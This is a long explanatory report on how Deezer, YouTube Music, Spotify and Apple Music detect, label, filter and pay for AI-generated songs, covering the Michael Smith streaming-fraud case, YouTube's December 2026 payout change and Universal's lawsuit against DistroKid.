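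The free playlist scanner has a similar purpose. Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry* (2026) notes that it appears beside an invitation to move one's music library to Deezer. When TechRadar's interviewer scanned her Tidal library, she learned that 1% of it was AI-generated, but she would have had to switch to Deezer to find out which tracks. The approach seems to win at least some customers. One forum member wrote in July 2025 of joining Deezer "exactly because of this technology".

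This doesn't make Lanternier's reasons insincere, but it is a good reason to check Deezer's claims about its rivals. In the notes to its October announcement, Deezer calls itself the "first (and so far only)" streaming service to tag AI-generated music explicitly. It used the same phrase in its July release and seems to have copied it without checking whether it was still true.

In August, Spotify had announced labels for AI Personas, some of which it would apply without the artist's agreement. It also said it would keep these artists out of all its recommendations. Spotify labels artist profiles, while Deezer labels albums. Deezer could perhaps still claim to be the only service that labelled albums after analysing their sound, but that is much narrower than the claim it made. A day after Deezer's announcement, YouTube Music began labelling songs, partly with its own detection tools.

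### The argument over an optional filter

Technology writers mostly liked the idea. Bonk (2026), in *Deezer Will Let Listeners Completely Filter Out AI Music*, summed up the news for Engadget as "Good riddance." The Polish site Spider's Web, in *Deezer wprowadza cudowny przycisk. Poprosimy na Spotify* (2026), called the toggle a wonderful button and asked for one on Spotify. The Dutch blog post *Deezer doet het* (Digimuziek, 2026) called it a plus for Deezer and predicted that the 15,000 Spotify users who had requested a similar feature would be very envious.

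Readers were more divided in the nine comments on the German site ifun's report, *Deezer* (Chris, 2026). One welcomed the switch because AI songs were not for them, while another had discovered many wonderful AI songs and didn't care how they were made. Two wanted the opposite filter, which would show only AI music. Another joked that the switch was arriving just in time for the next price increase. Nine comments are too few to judge listeners in general by, but Deezer could presumably build an AI-only filter from the same labels.

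Some Deezer users consider an optional filter too weak. When the company introduced its labels in 2025, two forum members asked it to remove AI-generated music altogether. Another member later argued that an extra button was unnecessary because Deezer already filtered its recommendations. That member had a fair point about recommendations but overlooked search.

People who make music with AI have the opposite complaint. In August 2025 a lyricist objected that Deezer had labelled some of their songs even though the lyrics were original and the lyricist had carefully reviewed the generator's output. The lyricist asked why a "half decent effort by somebody in their garage" should count for more than good lyrics over generated music. The complaint was about labels, but it applies more strongly to a toggle that hides the songs.

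According to Wieduwilt, Spotify similarly argues that artists use AI to very different degrees and that a yes-or-no filter misrepresents how they work. Wieduwilt responds that Spotify already keeps some AI songs out of certain editorial playlists, so it is willing to make such distinctions when it suits the company. Spotify's AI Persona label is also a yes-or-no decision, although it concerns how artists present themselves rather than how much AI went into a song.

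The usual reply to people who make AI-generated songs is that the switch is optional. Deezer keeps their songs in the catalogue, and anyone who wants to hear them can leave the switch off. A songwriter has no obvious right to appear in the search results of a listener who would rather not hear synthetic voices, however much work went into the lyrics.

This reply is convincing for songs that Deezer has labelled correctly. It is less convincing for human songs labelled as AI by mistake, because a listener who turns on the switch has chosen to avoid AI music and has not agreed to lose human musicians. The lyricist's case lies in between. Some listeners may object to any synthetic performance, while others may only want to avoid songs made without effort, and a single switch can't serve both. Separate settings for synthetic vocals and instruments would serve them better, but Deezer would first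 have to finish its research on detecting AI in individual parts of a recording.

### Why most AI-generated tracks stay on Deezer

In July 2026, Deezer said it would systematically remove AI-generated tracks that people had used for streaming fraud or that nobody had streamed for at least six months. Other AI-generated tracks can stay, and Deezer pays royalties on their streams except those it identifies as fraudulent.

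The company says removing or demonetising more of this music would need "careful consideration". One obstacle is the payment system. In late 2025 Lanternier told Reuters that paying AI music at a different rate would require a "massive change", according to LexisNexis. Rights holders would have to accept new rules, and someone would have to set the rate for songs that combine a human melody with a synthetic voice.

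Deezer would also save little money for other artists. It says that AI-generated music makes up 1% to 3% of streams and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% is still about right, AI-generated streams that can earn royalties make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. For that small gain, Deezer would risk cutting off the income of musicians it had labelled by mistake.

The July policy could still lead Deezer to remove a song because it was wrongly labelled. Deezer won't recommend the song, and once the switch arrives, listeners who turn it on won't find the song through search either. If a wrongly labelled song by an unknown musician then goes six months without a stream, it meets Deezer's condition for removal from the service, which would also affect listeners who never turned on the switch.

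## YouTube Music's labels on AI-generated songs

On 14 October 2026, YouTube Music began labelling songs "created primarily using generative AI". Listeners can't use the labels to hide these songs. Li (2026), in *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen*, quotes the company's example, a song whose composition and vocals both come from a generative model.

### Where the label appears

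The label is on the player page, the screen shown while a song plays. Tapping it opens a menu with more information. McNeal's example of the text is "This audio was altered or fully generated using AI." ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026) describes the menu as an explanation of how AI was used in the song, but the sentence McNeal quotes is much vaguer. It could apply to a song generated entirely by a model or to a human recording altered with AI, and it does not specify whether the voice, the tune or the guitar was synthetic.

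People can use the labels to avoid AI songs, according to McNeal's headline, but they will usually have to start a song first. Press reports place the label on the player page and mention none in search results or playlists. Someone listening with the phone in a pocket or through a kitchen speaker won't see it.

YouTube plans to extend the labels to its main app, where most of the listening happens according to ROMBO Magazine, but it gave no date in October. The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music* reports, citing Deadline, that songs labeled on YouTube Music will also be labeled when they appear in videos in the main app. YouTube could probably find these songs with Content ID, which matches uploads to recordings that rights holders have supplied. If a couple used an AI-generated song in their wedding video, the notice would have to make clear that it refers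 only to the music.

### Which songs are "primarily" AI-generated

YouTube's example settles the easiest case and not much else. The table applies the threshold to four songs.

| Song | Would it get the label? | How clear is the case? |
|---|---|---|
| A model makes the words, music and voice from a prompt | Yes | Clear |
| A person writes the lyrics, and a model makes the music and the voice | Probably | Open to dispute |
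| People write, sing and play the song, with one AI-generated instrument | Probably not | Depends on the instrument |
| People make the whole recording, and AI software mixes it | No | Clear |

The word "composition" leaves room for dispute about the song with human lyrics. Music publishers normally treat the words and the tune as one composition, so the lyricist could argue that the model made only part of it and that YouTube's example doesn't apply. But all the sound on the recording is synthetic, so YouTube will probably label the song anyway.

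Whether a single AI-generated instrument makes a song primarily AI-generated depends largely on how much of the song it makes up. An AI-generated tambourine behind a five-piece band doesn't, but an AI-generated piano that is a singer's only accompaniment may be half of what the audience hears. Instrumental music is even harder to classify because it has no vocals, so YouTube's example doesn't apply. If a guitarist improvises for three minutes over an AI-generated orchestra, either classification seems reasonable.

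Some songs fit only half of YouTube's example of "composition and vocals". A model may write the words and tune for a human band to perform, or a band may play its own song behind a synthetic lead singer, which would be enough for IFPI's "AI-Generated" label. YouTube's wording suggests that one of the two isn't enough, but because it is only an example, a song with just one could still get a label.

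According to *So sieht die neue KI-Kennzeichnung auf YouTube Music aus* (Nehrkorn, 2026), YouTube has also described the labelled songs as those in which AI played a significant role. This is a looser standard than "primarily", since an AI-generated lead guitar can be significant without being most of the song. "Altered", the word in the menu, is looser still and, taken literally, could cover a song that AI only mixed. "Primarily" is probably the best guide, because YouTube used it to state which songs qualify.

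YouTube uses a different threshold for subscription payouts than for labels. On 4 December, it announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) that it was excluding "fully AI" tracks from these payouts. A song that is primarily but not fully AI-generated could therefore have the label and still earn a share of subscription revenue.

### Objections to the threshold

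One complaint is that the threshold leaves too much AI use unlabeled. McNeal notes that songs with minimal AI use could avoid the label, but songs with quite extensive use might too. If a singer performed her own melody over AI-generated drums, bass and strings, YouTube could reasonably decide that the song was not primarily AI-generated. A listener who wanted to hear people playing together would then get no warning.

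The A.V. Club welcomed the labels but called them "very little, very late" and preferred Bandcamp's ban. Enforcing a ban still requires deciding what counts as "substantially" AI-generated under Bandcamp's rule.

Artists who use AI tools have the opposite complaint, that the label stigmatises them. Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* cites some evidence for this, a March 2026 study in which listeners engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI-generated, even when a human had composed it. The label alone may therefore put listeners off a song, however good it is.

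Waleed Diab, who heads YouTube's business development with the recorded music industry, told Axios that using Lyria, Google's music generator, or a similar product to help make a song should not reduce an artist's revenue or recommendations. In *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, Flynn (2026) also reports Diab saying that YouTube has not banned AI music because it developed as a site for users' own uploads and is reluctant to remove whole categories of content that might find an audience.

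Google, which owns YouTube, also has a commercial reason to be lenient with artists who use AI tools, because it makes some of those tools. YouTube was already experimenting with AI-generated music in 2023. Its *An early look at the possibilities as we experiment with AI* presents Dream Track, which produced soundtracks for Shorts, its short videos. Artists including Charlie Puth and T-Pain took part. The A.V. Club remarked that YouTube had helped create the problem it was now labelling.

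YouTube's interest in these tools doesn't make the threshold wrong. If YouTube labelled every song that involved any AI, including AI mixing, the label could appear on so much new music that listeners stopped paying attention to it. Many more artists would also risk stigma. Raising the threshold would reduce that risk but leave more synthetic music unlabelled.

A second label, like the "AI-Assisted" one in IFPI's proposal, might ease the conflict by letting a band disclose a synthetic string section without having its song grouped with fully AI-generated ones. But YouTube would have to rely mostly on the band to disclose the strings, and the band has little reason to do so if even the milder label drives listeners away.

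### How YouTube identifies the songs

YouTube combines its own detection tools with help from its music partners, including the companies that supply it with recordings. Press reports differ on what the partners contribute. The A.V. Club describes their help as information, which could be just a distributor's statement that an artist used AI. Free Press Journal and ROMBO Magazine refer instead to the partners' own detection tools.

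If distributors only pass on what artists tell them, dishonest uploaders can avoid the label unless YouTube's tools detect their songs. If distributors run their own detectors, they may catch some of these uploaders, but they may also flag human songs, which YouTube would then mislabel. YouTube may well accept both artists' disclosures and detector results.

YouTube has not published an error rate for its tools. This matters because of the size of the catalogue, which BGR's *YouTube Music Needs This One Key Tidal Feature* puts at more than 100 million songs. Suppose YouTube ran a detector on 100 million human-made songs. With the error rate that Deezer claims for its own detector, the number of wrong labels would be

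100,000,000 × 0.01% = 10,000

With the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for Deezer's published Fourier method on 30-second clips, it would be

100,000,000 × 0.66% = 660,000

YouTube's tools may do better or worse than either, but outsiders cannot tell. YouTube has also not published how many songs it has labelled, so nobody can compare its results with the counts from Deezer and Apple.

YouTube Music has failed to label some AI-generated songs. In December 2026, The Guardian obtained a major record company's internal report on AI music and made its own checks. AI-generated tracks with millions of plays had no label on YouTube, Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer and Tidal, according to *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026). Some releases were labeled on one service but not on another. The record company rated Deezer the most consistent.

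YouTube's threshold can't explain these missing labels, because the releases were fully AI-generated. They were also popular, so YouTube could have found them by checking only its most-played songs. It updated the tracks after The Guardian pointed them out, which suggests that it can correct a missing label quickly when a newspaper alerts it. The investigation doesn't show what share of AI songs YouTube misses, because calculating that would also require the number it labelled correctly.

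Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told The Guardian that the services were "very permissive" and relied too much on uploaders to disclose AI. This criticism fits Spotify's AI credits better than YouTube's labels, because YouTube uses detection. But detection has limited use if uploaders can remove the traces it looks for, and Houghton reports that some already do this with special tools.

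YouTube has not published an appeals procedure for musicians whose human-made songs are labeled as AI-generated. It has published one for videos, and it says it labels music by the same principles it uses elsewhere on the site.

### The video labels that came first

In November 2023, YouTube announced that creators would have to disclose realistic AI-generated or AI-altered video or face penalties. Its main concern with AI music then was imitation. YouTube's *Our approach to responsible AI innovation* promised to let people request the removal of content that simulated their face or voice, and to let music partners request the removal of AI-generated music that mimicked their artists.

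YouTube's disclosure rules took effect in 2024. From the start, YouTube reserved the right to add a label when a creator had not disclosed AI use, especially if the content might mislead viewers, according to its *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*.

In May 2026, YouTube began automatically labeling videos when the creator doesn't state whether they involve AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. It also made the labels easier to see. Nehrkorn reports that they now appear directly below the player for longer videos and on top of the picture for Shorts.

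These rules cover photorealistic videos but not stylised ones, according to Music Business Worldwide, so a cartoon video for a fully AI-generated song might need no label. BGR noted in September 2026 that the rules hardly applied to audio tracks and asked YouTube Music to add its own tag, which it did the following month.

For songs, YouTube looks at how much of the work a model did. It can't simply apply its video rules, which are mainly about whether viewers could mistake synthetic pictures for real footage, because realism is a poor test for music. Listeners don't expect a drum machine to be a drummer, and a human singer with heavy pitch correction can sound more artificial than a good AI voice.

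The correction procedure would be easier to carry over to YouTube Music. Creators who disagree with a video's label can usually change the disclosure in YouTube Studio, where they manage their uploads. If musicians could do the same, they could quickly remove wrong labels, but dishonest uploaders could also remove correct ones. Many musicians release songs on YouTube Music through a distributor, so they may have no upload of their own to edit and would depend on the distributor to correct the information.

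YouTube said in May that a label would not affect a video's recommendations or earnings. This is less reassuring for music because, besides the payout change, YouTube has been recommending low-quality AI-generated music less often, according to Flynn. YouTube has not said that the label triggers either measure, but a musician whose song it wrongly identifies as AI-generated has good reason to ask whether it does.

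### Provenance metadata and watermarks

Creators can't remove the label from every video. It is permanent if they used YouTube's own AI tools, such as the video generator Veo, or if the file contains C2PA metadata showing that it is entirely AI-generated. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that YouTube helps to steer. The group maintains a standard for recording where a file came from, which works roughly like this:

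1. The generator writes a short record stating that it made the file.
2. It calculates a hash, a kind of fingerprint of the content, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.
4. YouTube checks the signature with a matching public key and calculates the hash again. If someone has changed the content or the record, the check fails.

A valid C2PA record is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, because it comes from the generator itself and is very hard to forge. This is probably why YouTube doesn't let creators overrule it. But people can easily remove the record, sometimes accidentally, by converting the file to another format or recording it as it plays, so a song without one may still be AI-generated.

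A watermark is harder to lose than a C2PA record because it is part of the sound. The generator makes many changes to the audio that are too small for people to hear, and a matching detector looks for their pattern. A good watermark survives conversion to another format and moderate editing. It usually holds less information than a C2PA record, and other companies can read it only if the generator's owner gives them a way.

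Google adds a watermark called SynthID to audio from Lyria, so YouTube should be able to recognise Lyria's songs more reliably than those of outside generators. To recognise those, it needs metadata, disclosure or a detector that analyses the sound. Suno's promised watermark could help YouTube recognise a large share of them, if YouTube can read it.

These methods can show that a generator produced some of the audio, but that alone doesn't establish whether AI "primarily" created the song. If a producer puts four seconds of Lyria's output into a track that people otherwise wrote and played, a detector may find the watermark in those four seconds. YouTube would be right not to label the track, but to determine that, it would have to check how much of the song has the watermark.

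### A filter for labelled songs

Some listeners want to be able to hide AI-generated songs as well as see them labeled. Bonk (2026), in *YouTube Music adds new labels for AI-generated content*, followed the news with the request "Now please let us hide all of it." BGR had already noted that Tidal users could keep tagged tracks out of their streams, libraries and recommendations.

YouTube may be working on something similar. In October, ROMBO Magazine, citing TechCrunch, wrote that a filter was in development, and its headline presented the feature as certain to come. YouTube has not publicly confirmed the filter, and there is no release date. Flynn's account of YouTube's December announcement includes voice detection, the payout change and fewer recommendations for low-quality AI music, but no filter.

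If YouTube builds a filter, it will presumably use the existing labels, and the threshold for labeling would then matter much more. Songs by the lyricist whose words a model sings would disappear for anyone who turned the filter on, while songs by the singer with AI-generated drums, bass and strings might remain. YouTube would also have to apply the labels before a song reaches the player page, because a filter is of little use once the song is playing. Until then, listeners who don't want AI songs have to skip them one at a time.

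## Who gets paid: streaming fraud and YouTube's payout change of December 2026

Deezer's exclusion toggle and YouTube's labels do not change how a service divides its royalty pool. An uploader can earn money from AI-generated songs by having software play them, even if no listener ever comes across them.

### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, did this for years. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), describes his methods and includes many of his emails. Smith later pleaded guilty to one of the three charges, so some details remain allegations.

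Smith bought thousands of email addresses and used them to open accounts under invented names on services such as Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. He paid people in the United States and abroad to register the accounts, and at times he had 10,000 active. He usually chose family plans, which cost less per person. Programs on rented cloud computers then played his songs around the clock. Smith used VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, to hide from the services that he ran all the accounts from his home.

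In October 2017 he emailed himself an estimate of what 1,040 of these accounts could earn:

1,040 accounts × 636 songs a day = 661,440 streams a day

661,440 streams × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year

Each account would have played a song every two and a quarter minutes, day and night, and earned about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs. Smith could earn more than he paid in subscriptions because the services divide everyone's fees by share of streams, so most of his income came from the fees of real subscribers.

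At that point he had no AI-generated songs, and he soon needed far more music than he owned, because services get suspicious when an unknown song has an enormous number of plays. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in 2019. He had tried using a music publicist's catalogue and offering other musicians fake streams for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither gave him enough songs.

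In 2018 Smith began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company. Under a contract from February 2019, each month the company supplied 1,000 to 10,000 songs, which the chief executive described to Smith as "instant music", and Smith paid $2,000 or 15% of their streaming revenue, whichever was more. At the minimum fee, a song cost him between 20 cents and $2. The files were named with random strings of letters and numbers, so he generated song titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball".

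By June 2019 Smith was reporting 88 million streams in total and income of about $110,000 a month. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which is about 0.3 cents per stream. Prosecutors say only that there were "hundreds of thousands" of songs. If there were 200,000, each had about 20,000 plays in five years, or 11 a day across all the services, which is too few to make any single song look suspicious.

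Smith's bots brought in the money, and the AI-generated songs helped to hide the bots. The companies that challenged him had mostly noticed odd listening patterns. A distributor warned him in March 2018, months before he began streaming AI-generated songs, and in October it told him that it would remove his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. He denied everything and carried on. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that collects songwriting royalties from streaming services in the United States, stopped paying him. His representatives told it that his works were "human-authored", a lie that software for detecting AI-generated audio might have exposed.

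Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. That is less than the "more than $10 million" in the indictment and the $12 million he had boasted of.

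On 6 October, Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). In that announcement, US Attorney Jamie McDonald accused Smith of exploiting "super intelligence technology", referring to a song generator from 2018. Prosecutors had asked for close to four years, as Cooke (2026) reported in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. Cooke describes this as the first US conviction of a streaming fraudster, although Denmark had already prosecuted one.

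Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. The lawyers were nearly right about individual artists. Smith's $12 million comes to about $2.4 million a year, and YouTube alone paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the year to June 2025. If all of Smith's money had come from a pool of that size, an artist who earned $10,000 would have lost $3. But artists and songwriters together lost the whole sum, and because each lost so little, none had much reason to investigate.

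### Deezer's figures on fraudulent streams

Smith's case shows how one person committed streaming fraud, but not how common it is. The best-known figures come from Deezer. Wendel puts fully AI-generated tracks at 1% to 3% of the service's streams and says "up to 85%" of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

Deezer's figure of "up to" 85% is a maximum. Deezer doesn't say whether it applies to the worst month, one group of tracks or the whole year, and it gives no average. If 85% of plays of AI songs are fraudulent, genuine plays of those songs make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. If the average is 50%, they make up 0.5% to 1.5%, more than three times as much. Deezer may also have missed some fraud, since people like Smith spread their plays over many songs to avoid being caught.

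The figure doesn't establish Deezer's conclusion that the "primary purpose" of uploading these tracks is fraudulent, because it is a share of streams, not of uploaders. By Smith's estimate, his 1,040 accounts could play as many songs in a day as 33,000 people playing 20 each. A few people with bots could therefore produce most of the AI streams even if most uploaders were hobbyists with no interest in fraud.

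The 85% also doesn't measure stolen money, because Deezer excludes the manipulated streams it detects from royalty payments, whether the songs are AI-generated or human-made. Other artists lose money only to the fraud that Deezer misses.

Apple says AI music accounts for under 0.5% of listening, which is lower than Deezer's figure, but it has not separated real plays from fraudulent ones as Deezer has. YouTube has declined to give any figure.

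### YouTube's payout change

Deezer still pays for AI-generated songs when real people play them. On 4 December 2026, YouTube announced that fully AI-generated tracks would lose their share of subscription money from YouTube Music and YouTube Premium. These tracks can still earn advertising income, and musicians who use AI to help write or produce their songs remain eligible for subscription royalties (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'*).

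The starting date is unclear. Diab wrote that the change was "currently rolling out". Constantin's report treats it as already in force.

Diab says the money fans pay for a music subscription should go to the people who make the music. He told the Financial Times that YouTube had noticed a huge influx of low-effort music, which was taking market share and money from human artists, but added that the financial effect on artists so far was not significant. Both statements can be true if AI music takes little money now but its share is growing. Diab would not say how much AI music is on YouTube, so outsiders can't check how fast it is growing.

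According to the Financial Times, music executives lobbied YouTube for months to drop fully AI-generated songs from subscription payouts and pressed Spotify to do the same. Record companies stand to receive most of the money that AI uploaders lose, because they own much of the other music that people play. Michael Nash, Universal Music Group's chief digital officer, called the change "a very meaningful step" in YouTube's announcement.

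The rule covers only "fully" AI-generated songs, a narrow group. Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, notes that YouTube has not said where "fully" AI-generated ends and AI-assisted begins, or how rights holders can contest a decision. He expects some uploaders to add a human vocal or a sampled instrument to qualify for payment again. This would be easy for one song but more work for thousands, unless a script adds the same recording to all of them.

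If YouTube had stopped paying for every song that involved AI, it would have affected many more musicians and could have cut the income of those who only used AI for mixing. Boles cites a survey by the distributor Ditto Music in which 47% of more than 5,000 independent artists said they used AI somewhere in their work.

YouTube also recommends low-quality AI music less often, which Diab connects to a priority that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, set at the start of 2026. Fewer recommendations probably mean fewer plays, and so less of the advertising income that fully AI songs can still earn. Because the reduction depends on quality, YouTube could keep recommending a well-made fully AI song that earns nothing from subscribers, while a low-quality AI-assisted song might still qualify for royalties but reach almost nobody.

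### The singing-voice detector

The third part of the announcement is a tool that scans YouTube for AI-generated content that simulates an artist's singing voice. YouTube is starting to offer it to artists and their representatives. When the tool finds a match, the artist can leave the content up or ask YouTube to remove it. YouTube already had a similar tool for faces.

Sony, Universal and Warner, the three largest record companies, support the tool. Boles points out that the coverage doesn't make clear whether artists outside these companies can join, or whether the estates of dead singers can register a voice. YouTube has not published accuracy figures. Hard cases for the tool would include a tribute singer who naturally sounds like the original and a participating artist's own recordings on someone else's channel.

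The voice tool and the payout rule cover different songs. If a band plays its own instruments behind a cloned version of a famous singer's voice, the song isn't fully AI-generated and may still earn subscription money. The singer could have it removed, but only after signing up for the voice tool. A fully AI-generated song with a voice that resembles nobody's loses its subscription income, but it contains no cloned voice for the tool to detect.

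### A worked example of the payouts

Suppose that a service has a monthly royalty pool of $1,000,000, all of it from subscriptions, and divides it strictly by share of streams. Listeners and bots generate 100 million streams that month, 2% of them of fully AI-generated tracks. Assume that Deezer's figure of 85% is the actual share of AI streams that are fraudulent, that the service finds all of these, that there is no other fraud, and that the service never mistakes a human-made song for an AI-generated one.

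With no measures in place, each stream is worth one cent, and the AI tracks take $20,000 for their 2 million streams. If the service removes the 1.7 million fraudulent ones, 300,000 AI streams remain out of a total of 98.3 million:

$1,000,000 × 300,000 ÷ 98,300,000 ≈ $3,050

If the service excludes fully AI tracks altogether, as YouTube is doing with subscription money, they get nothing.

| Measure | Streams that count | Paid to AI tracks | Paid to a human-made song with 1 million streams |
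|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Removing fraudulent AI streams | 98.3 million | about $3,050 | about $10,173 |
| Excluding all fully AI tracks | 98 million | $0 | about $10,204 |

In this example, the fraud filter gives the human-made song an extra $173, and the payout rule adds only another $31. That fits Diab's statement that the effect on artists has not been significant so far.

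The result depends heavily on the 85% fraud rate. If only half of the AI streams were fraudulent, AI tracks would still receive about $10,100 after the fraud filter, and the payout rule would save other artists roughly as much as the filter. YouTube's numbers may differ considerably from Deezer's.

Fraud filters miss some bots. When they do, the payout rule would still keep a fully AI track from earning subscription money, however many fake plays it collects. But the rule can't stop bots from playing human-made or AI-assisted songs. Smith ran his scheme on other people's music before he turned to AI. A fraudster who switches to AI-assisted songs still has to rely on the service not noticing the bots.

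Wrongly excluding human-made songs can do much more harm than missing AI songs. In the example, the payout rule takes about $3,050 from AI tracks. Human-made songs would lose the same amount if the service wrongly excluded 0.3% of their streams. At the 0.66% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for Deezer's published method, the musicians affected would lose about $6,600, more than twice what the rule takes from AI uploaders. At the 0.01% that Deezer claims for its own detector, they would lose about $100. If the service missed a tenth of the AI songs, those songs would earn about $300 between them.

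YouTube also uses disclosures and watermarks to find fully AI tracks, which should reduce its errors. It could have staff check any song with a large income before excluding it. But a musician whose song YouTube wrongly excluded would still lose all of its subscription income, while everyone else's income would rise by a fraction of a percent.

The rule would matter much more if people started listening to a lot of AI music. If AI tracks made up 20% of streams and half of those were genuine, a service with a perfect fraud filter would still pay their uploaders about $111,000 of the $1,000,000, because real subscribers would have chosen those songs. It is harder to decide whether those uploaders should be paid than what to do about bots. Diab's principle gives a clear answer, but a subscriber who enjoys AI music might reasonably ask why none of their fee goes to the person who made it.

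### The CISAC forecast

Deezer's October announcement also mentions a much larger threat, citing a study by CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. They forecast that AI will put nearly 25% of creators' revenues, as much as €4 billion, at risk by 2028. If both figures refer to the same year, they imply total revenues of about €16 billion.

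This is a forecast of money at risk, and creators may not lose all of it. Wendel repeats it without explaining how CISAC and PMP Strategy calculated it, such as how often they expect AI songs to be played or what they assume services will pay for them. The organisations involved also benefit from a high number. CISAC's members want better terms from AI companies, and Deezer, which took part in the study, sells an AI detector. These interests are a good reason to compare the forecast with what has happened so far, though they don't make it wrong.

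Streaming has not come close to such a loss. AI tracks would need a quarter of the streams that count for payment to take a quarter of a royalty pool. On Deezer they had at most 1.5% of those streams, even if only half of their plays were fraudulent, so their share would have to grow more than sixteenfold by 2028. Payout rules like YouTube's would reduce the loss further by keeping fully AI songs out of the subscription pool.

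The risk may be greater for the money creators earn outside streaming. A company that needs background music for an advertisement can generate it instead of paying a composer, who then loses the whole fee rather than a small share of a pool. Neither YouTube's rule nor Deezer's fraud filter would affect this. The low streaming figures are therefore evidence against a quick loss of streaming royalties on this scale, but they aren't enough to judge whether the forecast is right for creators' income as a whole.

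### Universal's lawsuit against DistroKid

Record companies are also trying to stop AI songs before they reach the services. On 15 September 2026 Universal sued the distributor DistroKid in federal court in Delaware, calling it an "AI-slop pipeline", according to Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*.

Lockgroove's *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (2026) describes two kinds of claim in the complaint. Universal accuses DistroKid of infringing copyright by distributing sped-up and slowed-down versions of Universal's recordings without permission, and by continuing to send a track to other services after acknowledging that it lacked the rights. Universal also accuses DistroKid of deception. It says DistroKid presents itself as an ally against AI "slop" while flooding the services with it, which diverts money from legitimate artists.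 Universal stresses that it does not object in this suit to clearly labelled AI music.

Only the second claim is really about AI. The large sums reported in the press come from the first, in which Universal lists 1,000 recordings. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the maximum is $150 million. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, the total would be $750,000. Universal could win damages for a sped-up copy of a hit song without proving anything about AI, because it is still a copy of a human performance.

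On 4 December, the day of YouTube's announcement, DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. It says that Universal sued "to hobble" a competitor and that the accusation of inadequate filtering is "flat-out wrong". According to Lockgroove, the company argues that Universal has found only five instances, out of tens of millions of recordings, where DistroKid kept delivering music that no streaming service had flagged. DistroKid also says it charges a flat fee, so it earns nothing extra when a customer uploads more songs.

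The argument about the fee is only partly convincing. A customer who uploads 10,000 songs may pay no more than one who uploads ten, but DistroKid still gains from every new customer, including those who join to release AI songs. The small number of examples also may not help DistroKid much on a motion to dismiss, when a US court generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. How well DistroKid's filters work is mostly a question for later in the case.

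DistroKid also argues that Universal has more to gain from fake plays than any distributor does, because it holds roughly 35% of the market for recorded music. This would be true only if the bots played Universal's songs, since the pool is fixed and fake plays of other companies' songs reduce Universal's share. In the worked example, a company with 35% of the human-made streams would receive $343,000 with no measures in place and $350,000 once the AI tracks were gone, so $7,000 of the $20,000 paid to AI tracks comes from that company. DistroKid is more convincing when it says that Universal's own distribution businesses, including CD Baby and FUGA, would face the same objections.

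DistroKid, which says it delivers about 40% of all new music worldwide, is an obvious target because of its size. The Streaming Integrity Initiative examined 1,551 AI-made tracks submitted to its charts in early 2026 and found that 75.8% had come through DistroKid, nearly twice the company's claimed share of new music. That suggests AI uploaders favour DistroKid, but the sample is small and includes only tracks submitted to those charts.

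The suit may already have affected musicians. In October, while the case was pending, DistroKid began pulling tracks from streaming services. *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reported complaints from artists who said they had done nothing wrong. In the headline of *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit* (2026), Dylan Smith asked how many of the tracks were not AI-generated. A distributor that fears a lawsuit has good reason to remove doubtful songs, and an artist whose music it removes loses income from every service at once.

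Universal has sued a distributor before. In November 2024, it and two other companies sued Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore for at least $500 million. The parties settled in April 2026, and at the end of that month Believe started blocking tracks from unlicensed AI generators. The timing may be a coincidence, since the suit was about infringement and the settlement terms are undisclosed.

Universal has until 15 January 2027 to answer DistroKid's motion, and DistroKid's next brief is due on 5 February. If the judge lets the case continue, Universal could demand DistroKid's takedown records and details of its detection tools. Houghton (2026) reported in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* that Universal and Sony are also seeking DistroKid's data on AI songs through a motion connected with their copyright case against Suno.

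## Spotify and Apple Music: labels based on disclosure

Spotify and Apple Music label songs mainly using artists' own statements about their use of AI, whereas Deezer analyses the sound and YouTube does some of both. DistroKid, the distributor that Universal is suing, was the first to send these statements to Spotify.

### From the upload form to the app

Artists fill in a form on a distributor's website when they upload a song, and some of these forms now include questions about AI. The distributor ONErpm requires artists to state whether a track is entirely human-made, made with AI assistance, or partly or fully AI-generated.

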